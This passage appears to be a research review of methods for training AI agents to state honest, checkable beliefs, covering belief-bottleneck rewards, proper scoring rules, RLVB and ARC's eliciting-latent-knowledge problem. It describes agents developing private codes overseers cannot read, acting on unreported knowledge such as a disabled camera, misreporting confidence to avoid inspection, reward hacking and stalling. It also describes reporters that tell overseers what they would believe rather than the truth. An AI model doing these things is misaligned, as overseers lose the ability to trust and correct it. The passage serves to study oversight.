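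Singh and colleagues first trained the belief model on examples written by GPT-5.4 mini, mainly to teach it the format, and then trained both models together with reinforcement learning. The policy gets 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward at each step is

R = F × (T + C + D + S) / 4

and its parts work as follows:

- T, for tracking, is new / (new + missing) × (1 − stale / total). "New" counts the facts in the latest observation that the list records correctly, "missing" counts those it leaves out or gets wrong, and "stale" counts old claims that the observation contradicts. "Total" is the number of claims.
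- C, for correctness, is (correct + 0.5 × partly correct) / checkable. A claim is partly correct if it is true but its label is badly off.
- D, for diversity, measures how evenly the claims are spread over the seven labels. It is 0 if they all have the same label and 1 if every label is equally common.
- S, for success, is positive if the agent eventually completes the task and 0 if it fails.
- F, for format, cancels the whole reward if the list breaks the required format.

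Suppose an observation contains four new facts. The agent records three of them in its list and leaves one of the list's ten claims out of date, so T = 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. If eight claims can be checked, and six are correct and one is partly correct, then C = 6.5 / 8 ≈ 0.81. With D at 0.6 and S at 1, the reward is about 0.77.

Another language model does the counting for T and C. For C, it is given the true state of the game, which an overseer would not have outside a game.

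The diversity term is harder to defend because it rewards variety whether or not the evidence supports it. Singh and colleagues included it to stop the model from using one label for everything, but an agent that has explored the whole game and rightly labels every claim "confirmed" gets 0 for diversity. If it changed half of those labels to "almost certain", D would rise to about 0.36 and the total reward by 0.09, as long as the judge accepted the new labels. The reward therefore gives the model some incentive to understate its certainty.

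The trained model understates what it knows. Up to 84% of the claims it labelled "possible" were true, and early on, so were 68% of those it labelled "unknown". The diversity term may be partly responsible, but no experiment isolates its effect. Labels at the top of the scale were more reliable, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims true.

To measure this overall, Singh and colleagues gave each label a probability and calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what turned out to be true (1 or 0), where lower is better. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14, while the share of "confirmed" claims rose from 21% to 52%. But an agent that gave every claim a probability of 50% would do better, scoring 0.25. Singh and colleagues incorrectly describe their agent's score as below that level.

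Part of the problem is how the labels are converted to probabilities. The belief model's instructions define "unknown" as having no evidence, but the calculation assigns it a probability of 0, lower than "doubtful". A claim labelled "unknown" that turns out to be true therefore counts as the worst possible error. The score would be more informative if the model had stated probabilities itself and been rewarded for honest ones using a proper scoring rule.

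### What written beliefs cost

Singh and colleagues trained Agent-BRACE on one kind of text game, Quest, and tested it on three. On average, it completed 72.8% of games with a 3-billion-parameter model and 79.3% with the slightly larger Qwen3-4B, more than its competitors. An agent trained to choose actions directly from its full history completed 58.3% and 74.0%. *PABU* (2026), which keeps a compact record of progress and selected past events, came closest on the smaller model with 59.5%.

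The average hides a loss on one of the games. These are the success rates with Qwen3-4B:

| Agent | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct action | 61.5% | 65.0% | 69.5% | 65.3% |
| Trained, direct action | 74.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 88.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 79.3% |
| Agent-BRACE without T and C | 72.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 75.3% |

On Cooking, Agent-BRACE did worse than direct action and no better than the untrained model. It also took about 45 steps per game, compared with 32 for direct action. The gap in success persisted when the researchers repeated the comparison over three runs. Removing the two rewards for accurate beliefs raised the Cooking score to 82.0%, the best in the table, but lowered the Quest score by 16 points. Accurate beliefs may therefore help or hurt depending on the task, and a developer who trains only for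 performance would sometimes get better results without the rewards that keep beliefs accurate.

The uncertainty labels seem worth having for performance alone. When Singh and colleagues allowed only "confirmed" and "unknown", the average with Qwen3-4B fell to 65.3%, and when they replaced the claims with a plain summary, it fell to 45.3%. Training the belief model also mattered, as the average was 56.7% when that model stayed fixed while the policy learned.

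### Useful to the policy, readable to a person

A bottleneck rewards the agent for passing on information that its policy can use, whether or not an overseer can understand it. If the robot used "locked" to mean "unlocked" both when writing its belief and when acting on it, it would perform just as well, but its overseer would take each of these reports to mean the opposite. Everitt and colleagues describe this encoding problem for numbers inside a network, and it remains when beliefs are written in words.

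A false belief can also be useful. The customer-service agent that kept repeating its question would have done better if it had written, falsely, that the customer had ruled out that fault, because it would then have moved on. A reward for solving the customer's problem would reinforce the false statement.

The bottleneck also doesn't cover everything the agent acts on. Agent-BRACE's policy receives the latest observation, so the agent could detect that a security camera was off and take advantage of that at once, even if its list of beliefs never mentioned the camera. ABBEL's action call does not receive the observation, but it can still draw on what the model learned in training. If the model had learned that overseers rarely check a certain file, it could act on that without ever writing it down. Facts that do not affect the reward can also drop out of a written belief, just as they can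 from a network's internal one.

A separate program can maintain the belief instead. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) runs the Bayes update outside the language model and gives the model only the resulting probabilities when it chooses an action. The designers then know what each number means, but they need a POMDP model of the task, which they rarely have outside small problems. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes world models, built by hand for each benchmark, that answer an agent's questions about the current situation in plain language.

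Penalties for length could make written beliefs even harder to read by favoring a terse code that only the policy can use. No study appears to have tested this with human readers, and Lidayan and colleagues judged the readability of beliefs trained under a length penalty by inspection. Their training was also short, at 260 steps for the question-answering agents, so the model may simply have kept most of the English it started with.

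Experiments on other kinds of text give some reason for concern. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, trained a small model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. The model came to prefer the shorter of two equivalent phrasings, for instance by leaving out an optional "that", and this preference spread to phrases it had not been trained on. Its sentences were still English, and a penalty for drifting from the original model slowed the change.

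*When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) selects symbolic notations that help language models solve problems correctly with fewer tokens. The selected notations are often only "partially interpretable". *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) studies compact strings meant to be opaque to people but usable by language models.

A code could develop even without a length penalty. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that if training rewards only correct final answers, nothing limits how far a model's reasoning text can drift from human language. In their experiments, this training made the reasoning of two of three small models harder for other models to follow than training on written examples did. Separately trained copies of those two models also became harder for one another to follow, so learning to read one agent might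 not help an overseer read the next. The third model, which already solved many of the problems before training, showed almost no drift.

Shorter text is not always less informative, though. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason more briefly in 15 settings. In 11 of them, the reasoning became a worse guide to how the model would answer similar questions, mainly because the model's answers became less consistent. A reader could still usually tell when a hint had swayed an answer, except under the heaviest compression.

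The best protection against a private code in these experiments is a grader other than the agent. In Combination Lock, a belief could earn a point only if a different language model understood it, and Agent-BRACE's judge has a similar role. The programming task lacks this protection because the agent's own model does the reading, so a code that only that model understands would get full marks.

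## Scoring stated beliefs against the evidence

A grader that understands an agent's written belief still needs a rule for scoring it. If an agent reports a probability of 0.7 that a door is locked, finding the door locked doesn't show whether 0.7 was the right number. Proper scoring rules make the honest report the one that scores best on average. This works only if the report doesn't affect the agent's reward in any other way, and in training it often does.

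### When honesty gives the best score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. A common example is the quadratic loss, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The Brier score is the average of this loss across forecasts.

Suppose the agent believes that the door is locked with probability 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its expected loss is

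0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

and if it reports 0.9, its expected loss is

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

Some rules that look just as sensible are not proper. If the loss were the absolute difference between report and outcome, an agent that believed the probability was 0.7 would have an expected loss of 0.42 if it reported 0.7 but only 0.30 if it reported 1, so it would learn to exaggerate.

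To score a stated belief, the scorer needs only the outcome, not access to the agent's actual belief. Economists pay human forecasters, but money is of no use to a language model. Training doesn't need that incentive, because the algorithm changes the model toward higher scores regardless of the model's goals.

Now suppose that a report of 0.9 also brings the agent a benefit of 0.05, perhaps because the overseer then skips an inspection. The false report has a net loss of 0.20, compared with 0.21 for the honest report of 0.7, so the agent does better by lying. Doubling the weight of the quadratic loss makes the honest report better again, at 0.42 against 0.45. But if the benefit grows steadily with stated confidence, at 0.05 for every extra 0.2, the agent's best report is 0.825, and doubling the weight only lowers it to about 0.76. The scoring penalty has to outweigh any benefit the agent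 gets from misreporting, and even then a small distortion can remain.

### Confidence in one's own answers

The simplest use of these rules in training is to ask a language model how confident it is in its answer. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one encourages guessing, since a guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept this reward and subtracted the quadratic loss of the model's stated confidence. A model that has a probability *p* of being right, and says so, then expects

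p − p(1 − p) = p².

This grows with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Their model's average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other question sets, their model's gap was 0.21, still well below the 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correctness and the 0.40 for the untrained model.

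The weight on honesty can also be too high. If the quadratic loss counts double, a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. It would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can occur on some questions in ordinary datasets. They prove that the quadratic loss is safe as long as its weight is no larger than the reward for a correct answer. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is unsafe when a designer adds it to that reward without modification, because its penalties have no upper limit. With both at equal weight, a model with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69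 = −0.19, which is again lower than the reward for a deliberately wrong answer.

A report can also change the event it is about. Proper scoring rules assume that it doesn't, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy listed this as an explicit assumption in 1956. For example, a forecaster might publish a probability *q* that a bank will fail, which alarms depositors and makes the true probability 0.05 + 0.9*q*. The only report that is still accurate after publication is 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. A report of 1 makes failure 95% likely and a report of 0 leaves it only 5% likely, so both score better than the accurate report, with an expected squared error of 0.05.

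Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make this difference as small as desired if the report's influence is limited, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. An overseer who reads an agent's beliefs and intervenes gives the agent this kind of influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) finds that when forecasts are used to choose between actions, several competing forecasters can overcome an impossibility result that holds for one.

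### An exact belief from a simulator

Confidence in a final answer is only a small part of what an agent believes during a long task. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) study agents that gather evidence step by step and decide when to answer. They find that untrained agents often answer too early, sometimes just after writing that several answers are still possible. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), makes use of the simulator in which such agents usually train. The simulator has access to the possible hidden answers, their starting probabilities and what each action would reveal in each case, so it can compute the exact posterior after every step.

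In one of their tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which hid nothing. The posterior is now one half each for cups 2 and 4. On each turn, the agent reasons, writes a "belief line" listing the answers it considers possible, and then acts. The table gives the rewards for four possible next turns. The last column shows the share of true claims in the belief line, as scored by a judge that knows where the cylinder is.

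| Belief line | Action | Belief term | Action term | Total | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 2 and 4 | Lift cup 2 | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 1/2 |
| All cups | Lift cup 2 | −2.64 | 0.00 | −2.64 | 1/4 |
| Cups 2 and 4 | Answer cup 4 | −0.07 | −7.42 | −7.49 | 1/2 |
| Cup 4 | Answer cup 4 | −9.92 | −7.42 | −17.34 | 1 or 0 |

The action term compares the agent's action with the choice of a "teacher", a program that has the exact posterior and looks ahead. The teacher scores each option by the logarithm of the agent's chance of ending up right, minus a small time penalty. Answering now scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and lifting one more cup scores ln 0.98 ≈ −0.02. The teacher turns these scores into probabilities that strongly favor the better option, and the action term is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's action. The teacher would answer "cup 4" about once in 1,700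 tries, so the action term for that answer is −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is under cup 4.

The belief term scores the line itself, and has three parts:

- The decision part asks what action the line implies, and gives that action the teacher's score. "Cup 4" implies answering at once, so it gets −7.42.
- The logarithmic part treats the line as equal probabilities for the cups it lists, and charges heavily for leaving out a cup that could still hide the cylinder.
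- The width part charges for listing cups that the evidence has ruled out.

The last two parts are multiplied by 0.1. For "cups 2 and 4", only 0.1 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.07 remains.

Sin and colleagues added the width part because the logarithmic score alone would teach the agent to hedge. In another of their examples, three of 16 answers are still possible. The exact line scores −1.10, "all" scores −2.77, and a line with three wrong answers scores −50. The exact line scores best, as a proper rule requires, but an agent that isn't sure what it has seen loses very little by always writing "all". With the width part, "all" scores −43.4.

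The main version of RLVB uses only the action term. Its reward is based on a belief that comes from the simulator, which the agent cannot alter. The reward does not depend on the agent's belief line, so the agent gains nothing by inflating its stated probabilities, unlike the network that could raise *p* without moving a diamond. Training still affects the belief line, because each update makes the whole text of a well-rewarded turn more likely, including the reasoning and the belief line.

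### Rewards for truth and rewards for evidence

If the cylinder is under cup 4, the judge in the last column gives full marks to an agent that guessed "cup 4" and half marks to one that correctly wrote "cups 2 and 4". If the cylinder is under cup 2, the guess gets no marks and the honest line still gets half. The guess scores higher in half of the games, and both lines average half marks over many games, so this judge gives the agent no reason to prefer the honest line. Sin and colleagues make the same objection to the judge in Agent-BRACE, which checks claims against the true state of the game.

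The defect comes partly from the judge's scoring rule. A proper scoring rule can compare stated beliefs with the truth and still favor honesty. Suppose the evidence gives cup 4 a probability of one half. Under the quadratic loss, an agent that reports one half loses 0.25 every time, while one that claims to be certain loses either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. Scoring against the posterior also aims to favor honesty, but it removes luck from each score, so the training algorithm needs fewer examples.

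Rewards for final answers have a similar weakness. A plain reward for winning gives every step in a game the same credit, including the careful steps before an unlucky guess. It still favors looking on average, because an agent that guesses between two cups wins half the time, while one that lifts another cup and reads the result correctly nearly always wins. When Sin and colleagues trained agents with this reward, between 19% and 53% of the groups of games that the algorithm compared still contained no win after 50 updates, and the agent learns nothing from such a group.

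### What RLVB changed

Sin and colleagues trained three models that take images and text (Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-4B) on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes Minesweeper, the cups and a puzzle about which button lights which lamp. They tested the agents on new games from this set and on two benchmarks the agents had not seen in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture and has to identify what the picture shows. In RoboQuest, it carries out tasks in simulated kitchens, such as finding the parcels with an odd weight. Nobody can list all the possible states of these kitchens, so RoboQuest has no exact posterior.

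These are the percentages of tasks completed correctly, averaged over the three models:

| Agent | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| Untrained, with a belief line | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| Rewarded for winning (GRPO) | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Rewarded for winning and by a judge | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |

RLVB improved all three models on all three benchmarks, by 17.1 percentage points on average. The gain on RoboQuest is encouraging because it suggests that agents trained in simulators with exact posteriors can learn when to stop looking and carry this over to tasks without exact posteriors.

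RLVB's lead of 9.3 points over the judge may come from scoring actions, from using evidence instead of truth, or from both. The judge scored the agent's written beliefs at each step, and only the final result affected the agent's choice of when to answer. RLVB scored that choice directly. Scoring an agent's individual actions against the truth would help to separate these explanations.

The trained agents did better because they waited for more evidence before answering. Sin and colleagues count the evidence as sufficient when the posterior of the leading answer reaches 0.95, or, on RoboQuest, when the agent has seen everything the task requires. In 51% of HiddenGames episodes, RLVB agents had sufficient evidence when they answered, compared with 8% for the untrained agents. The figures were 12% and 0.4% on Pro-Worlds, and 74% and 36% on RoboQuest. With the same amount of evidence, the trained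 agents were no more accurate than the untrained ones.

RLVB agents also acted much more consistently with what they wrote. Sin and colleagues looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own belief line still listed several answers. Across HiddenGames and Pro-Worlds, untrained agents with a belief line gave a final answer on 3 to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the type of task, while RLVB agents did so on 0.1 to 2.2%. The largest change was for Qwen3-VL-4B on the tabletop tasks (the cups, the lamps and a similar puzzle with blocks), where the rate fell from 67.9% to 0.6%. On Pro-Worlds, nearly all of the remaining cases came after the agent had used its 35 moves and could only answer.

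The agents did become more reluctant to answer, which could explain this result, but on the tabletop tasks they still answered on 79% of the turns where their line listed a single answer, whether or not the evidence was sufficient. So on these tasks, what the agents wrote was a good guide to whether they would answer, and knowing whether the evidence was sufficient added little. When they answered after listing only one possibility, they gave that answer at least 96% of the time.

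However, the line may not cause the action. The agent writes its reasoning first, and both the line and the action could follow from that reasoning. To find out, someone would have to change the line, leave the reasoning alone, and see whether the action changes.

The lines were also often wrong. On HiddenGames, RLVB agents listed exactly the right possibilities on 41 to 60% of turns, compared with 47 to 48% for untrained agents, and on Pro-Worlds they did so less often than before training. This is partly because they reached later, harder positions that untrained agents seldom reached. In positions that both reached with several answers still possible, the trained agents' lines were exact more often.

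In one game, an agent had to find an orange cylinder under one of five cups. It lifted three cups and correctly wrote "4,5" for the cups that could still hide the cylinder. It then lifted cup 4, mistook the orange cylinder for a yellow one, wrote "5" and answered cup 5. The agent was transparent but wrong, and an overseer who could see the picture would have known from the written "5" that it had misidentified the cylinder.

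Because the reward penalizes delay only mildly, agents can put off answering or never answer. An extra step loses about 0.2 points in most tasks, compared with more than 7 for an early answer in the cups example. RLVB agents ended 19% of HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 7% for untrained agents, and nearly all of these were in Minesweeper. Qwen3.5-4B also learned to delay by taking steps that revealed nothing, such as turning on the spot in a maze. When Sin and colleagues tried rules that reject such steps, the share of steps that added evidence rose from 21% to 28% on the HiddenGames tasks that end with an answer, with little change in accuracy.

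### Rewarding the belief line itself

The main version of RLVB leaves the belief line ungraded, so Sin and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward includes it. Their cleanest comparison uses Qwen3-VL-4B, with the same number of sampled positions in each training run. The figures are again percentages of tasks completed correctly:

| Reward | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
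| No training, with a belief line | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Belief term only | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| Action term only | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Both terms | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |

Rewarding the belief line alone did not teach the agent when to answer. It left performance on HiddenGames unchanged and reduced it on the other two benchmarks. This run also omitted a rule that stops training from reinforcing actions the teacher rejects, because that rule would have reintroduced the action score.

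Adding the belief term to the action term made the lines more accurate. The share of exact lines rose from 39% to 57% on HiddenGames and from 60% to 82% on Pro-Worlds. The untrained model's shares were 47% and 77%, so training with the action term alone had lowered both. But with the belief term added, answer accuracy stayed about the same on HiddenGames and Pro-Worlds and fell by almost 10 points on RoboQuest. Three training runs of Qwen3.5-4B with small changes differed in answer accuracy by up to 4 points, so chance could explain the difference on Pro-Worlds but probably not the one on RoboQuest.

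The evidence from the other two models is weaker. With the belief term, Qwen3-VL-8B's lines were exact more often on both benchmarks (70% against 46%, and 75% against 71%). Qwen3.5-4B's lines were exact less often on HiddenGames (53% against 60%) and about as often on Pro-Worlds. But according to the paper's list of settings, the main Qwen3-VL-8B run used four times as many sampled positions as the standard set. The main Qwen3.5-4B run collected new positions every 5 updates instead of every 25 and had no reward for short reasoning. Differences between these runs and those with the belief term may therefore have other causes.

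The belief term also changed how closely the agent followed its line. In the matched runs on HiddenGames, when its line listed one possibility, the agent trained with both terms answered on 98% of the turns where the evidence agreed and 95% of the turns where the evidence still allowed several. The agent trained without the belief term answered on 83% and 44%. Sin and colleagues count this in favor of using the action term alone, because that agent held back more often when its line was overconfident.

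This is only partly good news for an overseer, because if an agent writes the same kind of line in both situations but acts differently, it is using information that the line leaves out. But some of the gap probably comes from combining different tasks. In the main run with the same model, the figures for HiddenGames were 66% and 32%, but there was almost no gap on the tabletop tasks alone. In Minesweeper and the maze, where the evidence is rarely sufficient, the agent seldom answered, regardless of what it wrote in its line, and this lowers the second figure. Pro-Worlds has no such mixture, and the figures there were still 47% and 27%.

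In these experiments, each term mainly improved what it scored. The action term taught agents to wait when their lines listed several answers, and the belief term made the lines more accurate. An overseer who needs to rely on the lines might prefer the agent trained with both terms, even though it finished fewer kitchen tasks. A developer who looks only at completed tasks would leave out the belief term.

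### Rewarding progress toward a known answer

An agent can have a useful belief without writing it down. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, train language models to play Twenty Questions, where the agent has to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each reply, their software measures the probability that the agent's own model gives to the secret word as the continuation of a fixed prompt. Their method, Delta-Belief-RL, rewards each question by the change in the logarithm of this probability:

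reward = max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0)

Here bₜ is the probability after question *t*. The agent also gets 2 points for winning and loses 0.05 for each question, 1 for repeating itself, and 5 for breaking the format.

This is a reward for truth, because it depends on the secret word, but the logarithm gives it much of the advantage of a proper scoring rule. Suppose eight words are equally likely. A question that splits them into two groups of four raises the probability of the secret word from 1/8 to 1/4 whatever the reply, which gives a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A guess at one word gets ln 8 ≈ 2.08 if it is right but only ln(8/7) ≈ 0.13 if it is wrong. The average for a guess is 0.38, so asking good questions gets more reward in the long run.

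Setting negative changes to zero weakens this argument. If the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.2, back to 0.1 and then to 0.2, the agent is rewarded twice for the same progress. Without the cutoff, the loss would cancel one of the gains. Auzina and colleagues kept the cutoff because training was less stable without it. The penalties for extra and repeated questions limit how much an agent could gain from such swings.

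When trained with the belief reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 won 24.8% of games with secret words it had not seen in training, compared with 16.5% when trained with rewards for whole games. The 4-billion-parameter version won about 34 to 36%, compared with 24.4% when trained with rewards for whole games. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, won 14.4%. The trained agents also did better at customer service and at solving murder mysteries, which were not part of their training. The belief reward had to stay small relative to the reward for winning. Training worked best when its weight was 0.1 and collapsed when it was 0.5 or more.

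Better questions did not always come with a visible change in belief. After training, the probability of the secret word rose faster in the larger model. In the smaller one, it rose at about the same rate as before, even though that model won far more games after training. The method was not designed to make beliefs legible. An overseer who doesn't know the secret word could compare the probabilities of a few candidates, but would have to include the right one.

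*Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) uses written beliefs to assign credit in another way. Its method, ReBel, compares each step with other steps that began from the same stated belief and combines the result with a score for the whole attempt. Training then adjusts the belief, the reasoning and the action together.

### What the scorer has to know

All of these scores depend on information that the agent lacks. Damani and colleagues need an answer key, and Auzina and colleagues need the secret word throughout training. RLVB doesn't need the correct answer, but it does need a simulator that specifies every possible answer, the starting probabilities and how likely each observation would be under each answer. Where the rules are unknown or open-ended, someone has to estimate the posterior, and errors in the estimate become errors in the reward.

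The belief lines are also cruder than the posterior because they list the remaining possible answers without their probabilities. This loses no information in the cups task, where the remaining cups are equally likely, but "locked or unlocked" would be a poor description of a robot's 98.8% confidence that a door is locked.

The results on RoboQuest suggest that agents might learn good habits in simulators and keep them elsewhere. But RoboQuest tasks have right answers that the researchers could use to check the agents afterwards. An overseer asking whether a software change will break a company's billing system has no set list of possibilities, and for some questions no one can check the answer even later.

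## When the overseer cannot check the answer

Answer keys and simulators don't help when nobody can answer the question. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, described this problem in December 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Latent knowledge means information that a model uses but does not show in its output. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report that information truthfully, even about events its overseers cannot see.

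### A diamond in a vault

In one example, an AI operates a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. The AI uses a predictor, a network that takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecast videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches for the actions whose forecast that model rates highest.

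Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might trap a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. If both forecasts show a diamond on its pedestal, they give no basis for choosing the first sequence over the second. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on building sensors faster than a capable AI can find ways around them.

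The predictor may contain the missing information. If the picture is going to tear an hour later, a predictor that forecasts the tear must somehow keep track of the picture. Developers could therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's belief state from its internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" If the answers accurately reflected the predictor's beliefs, the overseer could use them to reject plans that only look good, or base a reward on them.

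### Two reporters with the same score

Developers can train the reporter only on cases that people can judge. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

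These are their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" in four cases:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief holds a photo up to the lens, then takes the diamond | A hand with a photo, then the diamond | No | No | Yes |
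| A thief fakes the video perfectly, then takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters get full marks on the first three cases. They differ only on the fourth, which developers have to leave out of the training data because people would wrongly label it "yes". If it were included with that label, the direct translator would lose points for answering correctly. A proper scoring rule would not help, because it would reward the reporter for predicting the label.

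Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works however the predictor thinks, because they worry that methods suited to today's AI could fail with little warning soon after AI overtakes people. They reject a method once they can describe one coherent case, even an unlikely one, in which it might produce the wrong reporter. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail but give little evidence of how often it would. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that a method exists that works even in the worst case.

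### Better labels

One way to separate the two reporters is to label harder cases. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way others would miss, and label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and this person exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 would find nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer would contradict the label and score worse.

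However, a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100. It would get full marks and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to predict may produce knowledge faster than assistants can explain it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An AI that can explain why a protein folds as it does might need far more training than one that only predicts the shape. Better labels therefore require the reporter to simulate a better observer, but that observer may still get some things wrong.

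### Penalizing complexity or computation

Both reporters answer every labelled case correctly, so the labels cannot separate them. Training could instead penalize some other property of the unwanted reporter, and even a small penalty could be enough to favor the other one.

Penalizing complexity might favor the direct translator over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. The direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but that dictionary may be long. People think of a diamond and a vault, while the predictor may track what is at every point in space, or use concepts that people do not have. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this an ontology mismatch, and its *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that all of ARC's counterexamples depend on one.

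Suppose a human simulator takes 1,000 units of complexity. If the predictor represents the world as objects, the direct translator might take 200, and the complexity penalty selects it. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the direct translator might take 5,000, and the penalty selects the human simulator. The human simulator's complexity depends on how people think and does not grow with the predictor, so the penalty may stop selecting the direct translator as predictors become more capable.

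Penalizing computation is more promising. The predictor has already computed what happens in the vault, and the direct translator can reuse the results, while the human simulator has to make its own inferences from the video. This favors the translator only if the training cases require difficult inferences from the simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone might construct such cases.

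A related idea is to penalize the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it waits for. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a theft takes place. The human simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, in case a later clue reveals the theft.

In the counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still undecided. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training cases, the penalty favors it, and the reporter will then miss the theft.

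### Rewarding answers that depend on the predictor's state

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexamples that apply to them. One group starts from pairs of cases with identical videos, such as the first and last rows of the table. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, but the direct translator can give different answers. Training could therefore reward a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

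A reporter can get this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the number from which a computer generates seemingly random choices. Suppose a person watching the video would think there was a 95% chance that the diamond was safe and a 5% chance of some hidden trick. The reporter could answer "yes" for 95% of internal states and "no" for the rest. Its answers would vary with the state, but it would not answer "no" more often when the diamond was gone. It would still answer correctly in the labelled cases, where people are certain.

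Sam Marks won a prize for a different use of similar cases. In a series of hypothetical thefts, a screen with a fake picture goes up in front of the camera faster each time, in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. Once the screen rises fast enough to fit between two frames of the video, the human simulator abruptly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", while the direct translator's answer stays the same. Training could penalize reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little.

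This works if similar states of the predictor represent similar situations, but they may not. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses its meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly.

### Making the predictor depend on the reporter

Another group of proposals rewards the reporter for answers that help a second AI, which random answers would not do. That AI might have to use the reporter's answers to forecast the video or reconstruct the predictor's internal state. In a stricter version, the predictor itself has to make its forecast from those answers, much as an agent with a belief bottleneck has to act on what it wrote. A human simulator would leave out whatever the predictor knows beyond human understanding, so the forecasts would be worse.

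The weakness is that answers can be useful because they contain a code, for instance in the reporter's choice of words. Developers could allow only "yes" and "no" and require all the answers to be consistent, but nothing else would determine the answers to some questions, such as ARC's example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Twenty yes-or-no answers about the moon could encode any of more than a million messages about the vault.

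Developers can leave out questions about the moon, but they have to ask whether someone has tampered with the camera, and the video may not settle that either. A reporter could also put its code in the answer to this question. ARC counted this as a more demanding counterexample, since it assumes that the reporter can find an efficient code that passes the consistency checks, and awarded prizes to proposals that only this objection defeated.

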